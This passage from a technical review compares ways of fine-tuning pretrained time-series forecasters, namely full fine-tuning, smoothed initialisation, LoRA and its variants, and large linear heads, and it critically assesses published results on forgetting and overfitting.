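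Longer training had a similar but weaker effect. At $10^{-5}$, going from five passes to fifteen raised the final error from 0.21 to 0.35 on D1 and from 0.05 to 0.074 on D2.

Karaouli and colleagues recommend a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ as the best compromise between learning and forgetting. D1 and D2 required no compromise, because $10^{-6}$ gave almost the same error on D2 without any forgetting. The trade-off appears only in the harder pair, where the final error on D4 was 0.48 at $10^{-6}$ and 0.39 at $10^{-5}$. Even there the evidence is unclear, since $10^{-7}$ also gave 0.39. The study reports no repeated runs, so such reversals may be due to chance.

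These series contain no noise, so overfitting to noise cannot explain the damage. Someone who needs forecasts for only one series can ignore errors on all others, unless that series later shows patterns absent from its training history. This is more likely when the history is short.

In a later version of the study, forgetting was milder on real data. The 500-million-parameter TimesFM 2.0 was trained on four energy datasets in turn. Its root mean squared error on the first dataset was 1.82 immediately after training on it and 2.47 after training on all four. On the third dataset, the error fell from 1.66 to 1.55 after training on the fourth. Samformer, a network of 100,000 parameters without pretraining, had a larger increase in error on the first dataset, from 1.66 to 2.69. Restricting the number of weights is therefore no guarantee against forgetting. Mixing old examples into the new training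 data reduced forgetting in both models.

### Sharp minima and smoothed full fine-tuning

Zhang and colleagues propose instead that poor results come from the pretrained weights themselves. They fine-tuned Timer, a pretrained transformer, on eight public datasets and compared it with the same network trained from random weights. On several datasets, full fine-tuning reached the lowest training loss but a higher test error than training from scratch.

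The gap opened as the amount of data grew. The table gives mean squared errors on ETTh2, a dataset of hourly electrical transformer readings, for a 672-hour context and a 96-hour horizon. The last column gives the errors for the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose.

| Share of training data | From scratch | Full fine-tuning | Smoothed full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.363 | 0.295 | 0.283 |
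| 10% | 0.316 | 0.286 | 0.276 |
| 25% | 0.289 | 0.287 | 0.271 |
| 50% | 0.278 | 0.291 | 0.273 |
| 100% | 0.278 | 0.305 | 0.274 |

With all the data, full fine-tuning was about 10% worse than training from scratch. Fine-tuning therefore wasted part of the benefit of pretraining on this dataset, although it still improved on Timer's zero-shot error of 0.316. With 1% of the data, pretraining was a clear advantage.

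The rise in error with more data could also have a more ordinary cause. Zhang and colleagues trained for ten epochs, or full passes over the training windows, whatever share of the data they used, so more data meant more updates. ETTh2 has 8,545 training windows for each of seven variables, or about 60,000 in total. Ten epochs on 1% of these windows process about 6,000 examples, while one epoch on all of them processes about 60,000. If the best weights come early in training, a program that tests the model only once per epoch will miss them on the full dataset. Zhang and colleagues observe that full fine-tuning converged within the first epoch.

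Their own explanation concerns the shape of the loss around the pretrained weights. Near a minimum $\theta^*$, moving the weights by a small amount $\delta$ changes the loss by about

$$\Delta L \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H\,\delta,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. The steepest direction is the one with the largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}$, and a step of length $\epsilon$ in that direction costs $\tfrac{1}{2}\epsilon^2\lambda_{\max}$. A minimum is sharp if $\lambda_{\max}$ is large and flat if it is small. Flat minima may generalise better because the best weights for new data differ slightly from the best weights for the training data. A displacement of 0.1 costs 0.01 if the curvature is 2, but 1.0 if it is 200.

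Zhang and colleagues argue that large-scale pretraining leaves a model in a sharp region from which fine-tuning escapes only with difficulty. They therefore blend the pretrained weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ with random weights $\theta_{\text{rand}}$ before any fine-tuning:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{rand}}.$$

The model then trains as usual from $\theta_{\text{start}}$, with every weight free. This method is called smoothed full fine-tuning. The random weights come from standard initialisation schemes, and $\alpha$ is 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The method conflicts with the shrinkage argument of the previous section. Hao and colleagues pull the fine-tuned weights back toward the pretrained ones, while this method first moves the weights away from the pretrained ones, toward random weights that contain no knowledge.

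**The Hessian argument.** Zhang and colleagues assume that the Hessian at the blended point is roughly the same blend of the two original Hessians. The largest eigenvalue of a weighted average cannot exceed the weighted average of the largest eigenvalues, so

$$\lambda_{\max}(H_{\text{start}}) \lesssim \alpha\,\lambda_{\max}(H_{\text{pre}}) + (1-\alpha)\,\lambda_{\max}(H_{\text{rand}}).$$

If the random point is flatter than the pretrained one, the blend is also flatter than the pretrained one. This inequality is correct, but the assumption behind it is doubtful. Zhang and colleagues justify the assumption with a quadratic approximation of the loss along the line between the two points. A quadratic function has the same Hessian everywhere, so under that approximation the random point could not be flatter than the pretrained one. The approximation also holds only over short distances, and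 pretrained and random weights differ in almost every coordinate, so the curvature between them could rise or fall.

The evidence that random weights lie in a flat region is also weaker than it looks. It rests on earlier work showing that the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues is much larger than the square root of the sum of their squares, so most eigenvalues are positive and no small group of them dominates. But the ratio of these two quantities doesn't limit the size of the eigenvalues, because multiplying the Hessian by 1,000 leaves it unchanged.

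Zhang and colleagues also tested sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that looks for flat regions during training. On ETTh2 it reduced Timer's error only from 0.304 to 0.296, while smoothing reached 0.274. They conclude that such optimisers cannot repair a landscape that is already sharp. Sharpness may equally be a small part of the problem. Smoothing with $\alpha = 0.9$ mostly shrinks the pretrained weights by 10% and adds a little noise, because the random weights it blends in average about zero. Either change could help for reasons other than reducing sharpness. A run that only shrank the weights would help to separate their effects.

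Whatever the reason, smoothing usually improved full fine-tuning. It reduced Timer's mean squared error by an average of 4.1% with 1% of the data and 7.4% with all of it. On ETTh2 with all the data, the four runs with smoothing had errors between 0.274 and 0.276 and the four without it between 0.297 and 0.310, so random variation between runs does not explain the difference. Averaged over datasets and amounts of data, the improvement was 11.5% for TimesFM and 8.3% for MOMENT, another pretrained transformer. With all the data from ETTh1, a companion dataset to ETTh2, both models did worse than training from scratch without smoothing and better with it. TimesFM's error fell from 0.510 to 0.406, compared with 0.436 from scratch, and MOMENT's fell from 0.395 to 0.376, compared with 0.387 from scratch.

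Smoothed fine-tuning can beat full fine-tuning and still do worse than the untouched model. On ETTh1, Moirai's error was 0.419 zero-shot, 0.501 after full fine-tuning, and 0.448 after smoothed fine-tuning. On ETTm1, which has readings every 15 minutes, the pretrained forecaster Sundial had an error of 0.365 zero-shot, 0.428 after full fine-tuning, and 0.419 after smoothed fine-tuning.

The zero-shot results for TimesFM also cast doubt on its 11.5% gain from fine-tuning. Blending in random weights, without any fine-tuning, cut its error on ETTh2 from 1.865 to 0.382. Unmodified versions of Timer, Moirai, Sundial and TTM all scored between 0.277 and 0.316 on that dataset. The unmodified TimesFM's error was about six times theirs, probably because of a setup problem, such as unsuitable scaling or context, that the blending happened to offset. The fine-tuned TimesFM results come from the same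 experiments, so its gain is less reliable than Timer's.

Results on longer forecasts are also evidence against the idea that blending generally improves a model. At a horizon of 720 steps, smoothing made zero-shot forecasts worse in 16 of 19 comparisons across Moirai, TTM and Sundial, and better in only two.

Zhang and colleagues trained for ten epochs at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ and write in the appendix that "we report the best metric in all epochs". Their implementation details do not say whether they used validation data to choose the epoch or $\alpha$. They plot results against $\alpha$ on the test set, though they advise users to choose $\alpha$ by validation error and say that validation and test error follow similar trends. If they used the test set for both choices, they could pick the best of up to 40 combinations of $\alpha$ and epoch for smoothing, but only the best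 of ten epochs for ordinary fine-tuning. This advantage is unlikely to explain the 10% difference on ETTh2, because smoothing beat ordinary fine-tuning over a wide range of $\alpha$, but it could account for part of the gains of one or two percent elsewhere.

The method has largely not been tested on short, noisy series. Even the smallest ETTh2 sample contains about 600 windows, and ETTh2 is one of the more regular public datasets. Results for the pretrained model UniTS are a reason for caution, because the best amount of blending depended on the size of the dataset. Blending all the weights rather than about half cut the error on the large Traffic dataset from 1.138 to 0.877, but raised it slightly on the smaller ETTh1, from 0.656 to 0.662. Zhang and colleagues attribute the increase to insufficient training, since a small dataset cannot replace everything that the random weights erase.

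### Learning rate and number of steps

The runs in Karaouli and colleagues' table all trained the same weights and differed only in learning rate, yet their final error on D1 ranged from 0.10 to 1.60. The learning rate and the number of steps limit how many of the models allowed by the number of trainable weights fine-tuning can reach.

A linear model makes this exact. Suppose the inputs have variance $\lambda_j$ along direction $j$, and gradient descent minimises half the mean squared error. After $t$ steps, it has covered the fraction $1-(1-\eta\lambda_j)^t$ of the distance from the starting weights to the best fit in that direction. Adding up these fractions gives an effective number of parameters,

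$$k_{\text{eff}} = \sum_j \left[1-(1-\eta\lambda_j)^t\right],$$

which plays the same part as the earlier formula for a model with a penalty. The expected gap between training error and error on new data grows in proportion to it.

The earlier model has 1,000 parameters, and the variance is 1 in three directions and 0.0001 in the rest. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, it has about 4 effective parameters. Training for 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 1, or for 100,000 steps at 0.01, raises that to about 98, though all 1,000 weights are trainable in every case. Training briefly at a low learning rate fits the strong directions, which the data determine well, and leaves the weak ones near their pretrained values. Adam weakens this effect because it enlarges the steps for weights with small gradients.

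Studies of full fine-tuning have used very different settings. The last column below shows the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps. With Adam and a constant learning rate, this is roughly the farthest any single weight could move.

| Source | Model | Learning rate | Steps | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laglil and colleagues | Chronos-2 | $10^{-4}$ | 4,000 | 0.4 |
| AutoGluon | Chronos-2 | $10^{-6}$ | 1,000 | 0.001 |
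| Jerome and Simon | Chronos-Bolt, Moirai | $10^{-4}$ | 50 to 300 | 0.005 to 0.03 |
| Karaouli and colleagues | TimesFM | $10^{-4}$ | about 120 | 0.012 |

Laglil and colleagues fine-tuned Chronos-2 with the open-source library AutoGluon. Its documentation gives 1,000 steps as the default and suggests a learning rate such as $10^{-6}$ for full fine-tuning. Laglil and colleagues used four times as many steps and a rate 100 times higher, which raises the maximum movement of a weight from about 0.001 to about 0.4. Standard initialisation gives the weights of a layer with 768 inputs a typical size of about 0.04. Moving such a weight by 0.001 is a small adjustment, while 0.4 is enough to replace it. Real weights move much less than the maximum because successive steps partly cancel. If the steps pointed in random directions, the typical movements would be about 0.00003 and 0.006, still a 200-fold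 difference.

One of the clearest warnings against full fine-tuning comes from Laglil and colleagues, who found that it raised Chronos-2's MWQL on small datasets from 0.423 to 0.577 of the seasonal naive score. They attribute the damage to overfitting with 120 million free weights, but acknowledge that a fixed learning rate and number of steps may have made it worse. Their LoRA runs did less damage, but used a learning rate ten times lower. The results show that full fine-tuning for 4,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ is harmful on small datasets, but not what 1,000 steps at $10^{-6}$ would have done.

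A run can also fail long before repetition becomes extreme. In Jerome and Simon's experiments, the largest Moirai model had a MASE between 20.1 and 26.0 on Hospital in six runs with the smallest training samples. The best zero-shot model on that series, Chronos-Bolt, scored 1.22. Their rule allows only 50 training steps on a series this short, with one window per step. Unstable training is a more likely cause of such large errors than memorised noise, since memorised outcomes would stay within the range of the data. A gradient from one window is very noisy, and the log-likelihood loss they used for Moirai has no lower limit as the predicted distribution narrows around an outcome. The experiments do not separate these causes.

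A learning rate that is safe for one model may be destructive or useless for another. Laglil and colleagues fine-tuned the much smaller TTM at $10^{-3}$, ten times their rate for Chronos-2, and its score on small datasets hardly changed, from 0.494 to 0.492. A single failed run is therefore weak evidence of whether full fine-tuning could have worked.

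## LoRA, linear heads and other restricted updates

In full fine-tuning, the learning rate and the number of steps are the main limits on how far the weights can move. Other methods limit this further by freezing most of the model. For pretrained forecasters, *SIFT* (2026) lists linear probing, LoRA and prefix tuning, which adds trainable vectors to the model's hidden states. Some of these train less than 1% of a model's weights, while others train tens of millions, but the number of trained weights alone is a poor predictor of overfitting.

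### The LoRA update

A linear layer multiplies an input vector $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. LoRA keeps $W$ fixed and adds a second path, called an adapter:

$$h = Wx + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BAx.$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the input to $r$ numbers, where $r$ is the rank, and $B$ turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output. The constant $\alpha$ scales the change. Training starts with small random values in $A$ and zeros in $B$, so $BA$ is zero and the model's first forecast is its zero-shot forecast. After training, the user can add $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W$, which makes the adapted model as fast as the original.

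For a layer with 768 inputs and 768 outputs, $W$ has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights. The number of weights in $A$ and $B$ is proportional to the rank. At rank 8, they have 8 × 768 = 6,144 each, or 12,288 together, which is 2.1% of the number in $W$.

Users also choose which layers get adapters. Adapters usually go in the attention layers, where query and key vectors determine how much weight each patch gives the others, and value vectors determine what information it takes from them. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Building Energy Systems using Time-Series Foundation Models* (Park, Germain and colleagues, 2025) adapted only the query and value matrices of Chronos. *TRACE* (Li and Zhu, 2025) started with adapters on all seven linear layers in each of MOMENT's 12 blocks, 84 in total. Two runs at the same rank can therefore differ several-fold in how many weights they train.

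### What low rank limits

The matrix $BA$ has rank at most $r$. At rank 8, the adapter responds to only eight of the 768 independent directions in the input, and its changes to the output lie in an eight-dimensional space. If the ideal change to $W$ has a higher rank, LoRA can only approximate it. The best approximation keeps the $r$ largest singular values, which measure how strongly a matrix acts in each of its independent directions. If the ideal change has singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1, a rank-1 update captures 16/22, or 73%, of the sum of the squared singular values, and a rank-2 update captures 91%.

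This limit applies to each matrix separately. Dozens of adapters interact through attention and nonlinear layers, so the forecasts can change in much more complicated ways than any one matrix does. A 12-block transformer of width 768 with rank-8 adapters on its query and value matrices has 294,912 trainable weights. For the 50 training values of the Hospital series, that is about 5,900 weights per value, which is far fewer than with full fine-tuning but still plenty to memorise noise.

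A low-rank update can also spread a correction to inputs that never occur in the training data. Suppose that in the earlier feature-distortion example, a single layer forecasts the change in demand as $x_1 + x_2$ (recent growth plus a holiday marker). The true growth effect is again 1.44, and the training history contains no holidays. Full fine-tuning of the layer leaves the holiday effect at 1, because $x_2$ is always zero during training. A rank-one adapter adds $b(a_1x_1 + a_2x_2)$ to the forecast. If it starts at $b = 0$, $a_1 = 0.8$ and $a_2 = 0.6$, gradient descent corrects the growth effect by raising $b$ to 0.47 and $a_1$ to 0.93. But $b$ also multiplies $a_2$, so the holiday effect rises to 1.28.

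A higher rank reduces this side effect, so the lowest rank is not necessarily the safest. While $A$ is still close to its random starting values, correcting the response to one input direction typically changes the response to an unrelated direction by about $1/\sqrt{r}$ as much, which is half at rank 4 and an eighth at rank 64.

### How far an adapter can move the model

The rank of a LoRA update does not limit its size. Multiplying $B$ by 1,000 makes the update 1,000 times larger but leaves its rank the same. The size depends on $\alpha$, the learning rate, the number of steps and the initial values of $A$.

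In a 768 × 768 layer with rank 8, $\alpha = 16$ and starting values of about 0.02 in $A$, 1,000 steps of Adam at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ can bring each entry of $B$ to about 0.1. If all entries reach that size, a typical entry of $W$ changes by about 0.011, roughly a quarter of the typical size of a weight in such a layer at initialisation. But in the direction where these small changes add up, the update can multiply the length of an input vector by about 8.7, whereas a random matrix with entries of typical size 0.04 multiplies it by at most about 2.2. Real steps partly cancel, so real updates are smaller, but the low-rank form does not prevent an update this large.

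Under the same worst-case assumption, full fine-tuning at that learning rate could produce a factor of 77. LoRA is therefore often gentler than full fine-tuning at equal settings, for reasons that have little to do with the number of directions. Laglil and colleagues also used a lower learning rate in their LoRA runs, which restricted movement even more.

Changing the rank can change the size of the steps as well. Dey, Dev and Schoen-Phelan (2026), in *One-for-All*, derive the approximate update for plain gradient descent. If $\beta$ is the factor that multiplies $BA$ and $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance of the starting values in $A$, then

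$$\beta BA \approx -\,\eta\,\beta^2 r\,\sigma_A^2 \sum_{k} v_k z_k^{\top},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $z_k$ is the layer's input at step $k$ and $v_k$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. With the standard factor $\beta = \alpha/r$, the update is proportional to $\alpha^2/r$, so a rank-64 adapter initially moves the model only a sixteenth as far as a rank-4 adapter. Dey and colleagues use $\beta = \alpha/\sqrt{r}$ instead, a variant called rank-stabilised LoRA, which removes the dependence on rank.

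The result is different with Adam because its steps in $B$ are about the same size however small the gradients are. Early movement is then proportional to $\beta r$, so it is independent of rank with the standard factor but grows with $\sqrt{r}$ with the rank-stabilised factor. If a study varies the rank and keeps every other setting fixed, the differences it finds may therefore come from changes in step size.

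Dropout limits the size of the update indirectly. During training, it sets each of the adapter's inputs to zero with probability $p$ and enlarges the others to compensate. Under squared loss, this adds on average

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j x_j^2\,\delta_j^2$$

to the loss for each output, where $\delta_j$ is the adapter's weight on input $j$. The penalty pulls the adapter toward zero, and so pulls the model toward its pretrained forecasts. At $p = 0.1$ its coefficient is only 0.11, so dropout at this level cannot be expected to undo the effect of an excessive learning rate or thousands of repeated passes over a few windows.

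LoRA can underfit too. Because $B$ starts at zero, the gradient for $A$ is zero at the first step and small for some time afterwards. Too few steps or too low a learning rate leave the forecasts almost unchanged. The adapters may also be in the wrong place to make the correction the data support. If zero-shot forecasts are too low by a constant amount, adding one number would fix them, but adapters on the query and value matrices have to produce that shift indirectly, by changing how the model combines information from different patches.

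### How much the rank matters

Park and colleagues tested several ranks on data from an office building in Japan. They forecast four signals in eight zones and four seasons, giving 32 series per signal. The values are 15 minutes apart and cover only working days. A 200-million-parameter version of Chronos read 24 hours of context and predicted the next six hours. Each model trained for 1,000 steps on the three months before the test period, roughly 6,000 values per series. The test covered 40 working days. The table gives the average quantile loss over the 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 levels, divided by the mean size of the training values.

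| Signal | Zero-shot | LoRA, rank 4 | LoRA, rank 16 | LoRA, rank 64 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| CO2 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Lighting and appliances | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| Heating and cooling | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.47 |

Training sixteen times as many weights made no visible difference. LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning on all four signals, but the differences were smaller than the standard deviation across zones and seasons, which was 0.05 for occupancy and about 0.33 for heating and cooling. Much of that variation comes from zones that are harder to forecast with any method, so comparing the two methods zone by zone would be a better test, but Park and colleagues report only the averages.

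LoRA's advantage over full fine-tuning appears mainly in the predicted ranges. For occupancy, both methods had a MASE of 0.18, but rank-4 LoRA had an interval score of 2.71, compared with 2.91 for full fine-tuning. This score penalises wide ranges and missed outcomes, so lower is better. Overconfidence after full fine-tuning could explain the difference, but the score does not show whether the ranges were too narrow or too wide.

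In another test, Park and colleagues fine-tuned models on data from one second-floor zone and used them to forecast zones on two other floors without further training. LoRA had a lower quantile loss than full fine-tuning in all eight comparisons, by 4% to 22%. The largest differences were for CO2, where the third-floor loss was 0.079 with LoRA and 0.101 with full fine-tuning. This is some evidence that LoRA preserved more of what carries over between series, although all the models were fine-tuned on the same zone.

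The large gains over zero-shot forecasting are less informative. A 24-hour context contains only one daily cycle, which is too short to show which parts repeat. In a separate test on occupancy, zero-shot accuracy improved as the context grew to five working days. Fine-tuning partly taught the model the building's daily routine, which a longer context would have supplied without training. A history of 6,000 values with a strong daily cycle is also very different from a short, noisy one. Park and colleagues varied the amount of training data from one week to nine months. With less than about two months of data, LoRA lost accuracy more gradually than neural networks trained from scratch, but the comparison did not include full fine-tuning.

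Dey and colleagues tried a much wider range of ranks. Their model, One-for-All, is built on GPT-2, a language model with no training on time series, rather than on a pretrained forecaster. They froze its attention layers and put rank-stabilised adapters on the output layers and on the positional embeddings, which encode the order of the inputs. The table gives the model's mean squared errors on electrical transformer and weather data after training on all the training data and on 10% of it.

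| Rank | Trained weights (millions) | Error, all data | Error, 10% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 128 | 4.4 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 256 | 8.8 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 512 | 17.6 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| 1024 | 35.2 | 0.33 | 0.44 |

Ranks 2 and 4 underfit. Dey and colleagues describe the error at rank 2 as within 15% of the best, but in their table it is 24% higher with all the data and 17% higher with a tenth of it. Above rank 64, the error rises slightly when data are scarce. This may be mild overfitting, or it may be because the rank-stabilised factor makes early updates larger at higher ranks, if the optimiser is Adam. Increasing the rank from 16 to 1024 trains 64 times as many weights and raises the error by at most about 5%.

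A language model has more to learn about time series than Chronos does, so the minimum of rank 8 is weak evidence about pretrained forecasters. Dey and colleagues say that standard LoRA needs a rank of 256 or more to match the accuracy of their rank-stabilised version at rank 16. However, their table has no results for standard LoRA, and Park and colleagues' results show no need for such high ranks in Chronos. Li and Zhu found that ranks 2 and 3 worked best for MOMENT. Rank 4 or 8 is a reasonable starting point for a pretrained forecaster, and a limited validation set is probably better used to choose the learning rate and number of steps than to tune the rank.

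### Frozen models with very large heads

Linear probing avoids the distortion of pretrained features because it leaves them alone. If the output layer is small, it is also one of the most restricted ways to adapt a model. But some output layers are enormous. MOMENT divides a context of 512 values into 64 patches and represents each patch by a vector of 768 numbers. Its forecasting head joins these vectors into one list of 64 × 768 = 49,152 numbers and connects every one of them to every future step. Ignoring constant terms, the number of weights for a horizon of $H$ steps is

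$$64 \times 768 \times H.$$

The linear head has 4.7 million weights at a horizon of 96, 9.4 million at 192 and 35.4 million at 720. The 720-step head is more than a quarter the size of the whole 125-million-parameter model. In Li and Zhu's comparison of computing costs, it had more than seven times as many trained weights as the LoRA adapters on all 84 linear layers. Models that apply the same output block to every patch, such as Chronos-2, avoid this growth because they reuse the same weights for longer horizons.

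Pretraining does little to prevent overfitting in MOMENT's forecasting head. MOMENT was pretrained to fill in missing patches, so the head has to be trained on the target data, and there is no good zero-shot forecast to keep it close to. The head also has 49,152 separate weights for each future step, and each training window provides only one outcome for that step.

Li and Zhu make the head smaller by adding an intermediate layer. A shared 768 × 96 matrix first reduces each patch vector to 96 numbers, and the head then connects the resulting 64 × 96 = 6,144 numbers to the future steps. At a horizon of 720, this takes

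$$768 \times 96 + 6{,}144 \times 720 = 4{,}497{,}408$$

weights, a reduction of 87%. They compared the two heads on seven datasets, with three horizons each and five runs per result. The smaller head had a lower mean squared error in 17 of the 21 comparisons, the same error in three and a higher error in one.

Most of the improvements are below 1%. The largest is on a dataset of exchange rates for eight currencies, where the smaller head reduced the error at a horizon of 96 from 0.122 to 0.105, or about 14%. That dataset has 4,704 training windows per currency, or 37,632 in total. The original head has more weights than that for each future step (49,152), so in principle it could fit every training outcome exactly. The smaller head therefore helped most where overfitting should in theory be worst, but this is only one dataset, and the improvement shrank to 5% at a horizon of 192 and less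 than 1% at 336.

The method of reduction seems to matter less than the amount. In further tests that also adapted some of MOMENT's inner layers, Li and Zhu kept the first 96 numbers of each patch vector and discarded the other 672. This version's mean squared error averaged 0.320 over the 18 results they report, the same as with the learned reduction. Reducing the vectors with a convolution did worse, and was usually worse than ordinary linear probing.

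Small correction layers that adapt a finished forecast at test time also need more weights as the horizon grows. *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) counts the weights in several such methods. On the electrical transformer datasets, extending the horizon from 96 to 720 steps increases the count from about 130,000 to 3.7 million for a method with dense matrices, and from 26,000 to 110,000 for a low-rank one.

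Adding LoRA to MOMENT's original head gave a higher error than linear probing alone in 18 of Li and Zhu's 21 comparisons, though never by more than 2%. The head probably already had as much flexibility as the data could support. Extreme scarcity does not explain the result, because even the smallest of the seven datasets, the exchange rates, has tens of thousands of training windows across its currencies.

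### AdaLoRA, DoRA and Time-PEFT

Standard LoRA gives every adapted matrix the same rank. AdaLoRA starts with more directions than it needs and removes the least useful ones during training. It writes the update as $P\Lambda Q$, where the columns of $P$ and the rows of $Q$ are directions and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds their strengths. It ranks the directions by multiplying each weight by its gradient, which approximates how much the loss would change without that weight. It then sets the lowest-ranked entries of $\Lambda$ to zero, so some matrices end up with a higher rank than others.

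TRACE instead switches whole adapters on or off. After some training, it repeatedly turns off a random subset of the 84 adapters and measures how sensitive the validation loss is to each of the rest. It uses random subsets because an adapter's importance depends on which others are active. It then removes the least important adapters and continues training. This procedure needs validation data just to decide which weights to train, and little can be set aside from a series of 50 or 100 values.

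AdaLoRA and TRACE improve forecasts only slightly. Li and Zhu tested AdaLoRA with their smaller head, and it beat the head without adapters in only eight of 21 comparisons. TRACE beat the head without adapters in 18, usually by about 1% or less. Li and Zhu put TRACE's advantage over AdaLoRA at 2.1% to 3.8%, but in their results it reaches 2.1% in only three comparisons, and AdaLoRA has the lower error in three others.

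DoRA, short for weight-decomposed low-rank adaptation, separates the length of each column of the weight matrix from its direction:

$$W' = m\,\frac{W + BA}{\lVert W + BA\rVert_c}.$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_c$ is the length of each column, and $m$ contains one trainable length per column, which starts at its pretrained value. For a 768 × 768 matrix, this adds 768 trainable numbers. Because $m$ sets the length of each column, the low-rank part can change only its direction, and a growing $BA$ cannot lengthen it. A column can still turn far from its pretrained direction, so DoRA does not rule out overfitting either.

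Li and Zhu compare these methods side by side only on language tasks. The language model DeBERTaV3-base averaged 88.6 on eight tasks from the GLUE benchmark with full fine-tuning, 88.1 with LoRA, 88.9 with AdaLoRA and 89.0 with DoRA. On RTE, which has only about 2,500 training examples, LoRA scored lowest of the four, at 85.6 compared with 86.9 for full fine-tuning. The algebra of low-rank updates is the same in a forecaster, so LoRA may not be the best choice there either when data are scarce. The sizes of the differences do not carry over, because overlapping time-series windows are much less independent than sentences from separate documents.

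*A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes MixFT, which divides a varied collection of series into more uniform groups and trains small modules for each group. Each module then has a simpler task but fewer observations to learn from, which is a poor tradeoff if the collection is already small.

*Time-PEFT*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), addresses the earlier decision of whether to adapt a model to a dataset at all. It measures a dataset's temporal complexity, which reflects how hard it is to find useful patterns over time, and its multichannel complexity, which reflects how much knowing one variable helps to explain another. It uses these measures to identify datasets complex enough for a pretrained model to need further training, and to guide the design of a lightweight method for adapting to them. In the study's experiments,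 the method improved forecasts on complex datasets.

Measuring the data before training could save a user from fine-tuning that is unlikely to help. But patterns in a noisy series can be hard to find because there are few to learn. Monthly patient counts with large random swings may look as complex as a series with an intricate but stable cycle, though only the second would benefit from adaptation. The multichannel measure doesn't help with a single series, and with 50 observations a chance correlation between two variables can look like a real one.

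## Zero-shot, LoRA and full fine-tuning compared on the same datasets

Several studies have tested the same pretrained models zero-shot, with LoRA and after full fine-tuning, and their results conflict. LoRA raised Chronos-2's error by 13% on the small datasets of one benchmark but lowered it by about 4% in a study of electricity demand. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies used very different amounts of data, training settings and tests.

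### Thirty datasets, each reduced to one series

Jerome and Simon worked with the least data. When a dataset contained many series, they standardised up to 50 of them (100 or 200 for two collections) and averaged them into one. They trained each model on the first 60% of the resulting series and forecast up to five windows in the last 20%. The middle 20% could serve as context, but they did not use it for training or model selection. They fine-tuned two sizes of Chronos-Bolt and three of Moirai, with three random seeds for each setting.

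With all the training data, LoRA improved on zero-shot forecasting for 16 of the 30 datasets, but the median gain was 0.6%. It was more than 5% better on three and more than 5% worse on 11. These figures compare each dataset's best LoRA model with its best zero-shot model, which may be a different model. Averages for individual models also favour zero-shot forecasting. LoRA raised the mean MASE from 0.88 to 1.04 for the smaller Chronos-Bolt and from 1.04 to 1.12 for the largest Moirai, although a few datasets with high errors dominate these means.

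The largest losses were on short series. The number of test windows below follows from the length of each series and its horizon.

| Dataset | Training values | Test windows | Best zero-shot MASE | Change in error with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4-Weekly | 227 | 5 | 0.509 | +52% |
| M4-Monthly | 46 | 1 | 0.357 | +51% |
| M3-Quarterly | 26 | 1 | 0.279 | +28% |
| Tourism-Monthly | 145 | 2 | 1.364 | +23% |
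| M4-Hourly | 420 | 5 | 0.738 | +15% |
| Rideshare | 197 | 2 | 0.326 | +10% |

Full fine-tuning beat zero-shot forecasting on only nine datasets and LoRA on nine. On the smallest training samples, its MASE also varied more between seeds, with an average standard deviation of 0.095 compared with 0.058 for LoRA. The largest Moirai model's extreme failures on the Hospital dataset also came from these samples.

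### The 700-value rule

Jerome and Simon turn these results into a rule. If a series has fewer than 700 training values and a seasonal strength of at least 0.05, they advise using a zero-shot forecast and skipping fine-tuning. They define seasonal strength as

$$S = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R)}{\operatorname{Var}(Y-T)},$$

where $Y$ is the series, $T$ its trend and $R$ what remains after removing both trend and seasonal cycle. It is near 1 if the cycle explains almost all the variation around the trend and near 0 if it explains none.

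Ten of the 30 datasets meet both conditions. Jerome and Simon chose the threshold after seeing the results, to include an influenza-like illness dataset with 579 training values. The next longest series has 4,383, so a threshold of 1,000 or 4,000 would have split the datasets the same way.

The rule is mainly about choosing between pretrained and classical models when little history is available. With less than 20% of the training data, zero-shot forecasts won on all ten datasets, but six of those wins were by default, because the series were too short to fit any classical method. With all the training data, a classical method won on four of the ten. On Hospital, for example, exponential smoothing had a MASE of 0.83, compared with 1.22 for the best zero-shot model.

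The advice against fine-tuning has narrower support. Five of the six datasets in the table meet the rule's conditions (Rideshare just misses, with a seasonal strength of 0.048), and the same training settings were used for all of them. The rule is a reasonable guide to what to try first, but some other form of fine-tuning might have worked.

One result suggests that a better method could have helped. On M3-Monthly, ARIMA had a MASE of 0.60, compared with 2.06 for the best zero-shot model. ARIMA estimated its few parameters from 49 training values, which apparently contained a lasting pattern that the pretrained models did not pick up from their context. The test period has room for only one forecast, though, so luck may account for part of the difference.

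### Roughness and unpredictability

The datasets where classical methods caught up early with pretrained ones tended to have little noise. The median noise ratio was 0.05 on these six datasets, 0.44 where classical methods caught up late and 0.25 where they never did. Jerome and Simon had expected classical methods to catch up after less data on noisy series, because pretraining can't help much when a series is mostly unpredictable.

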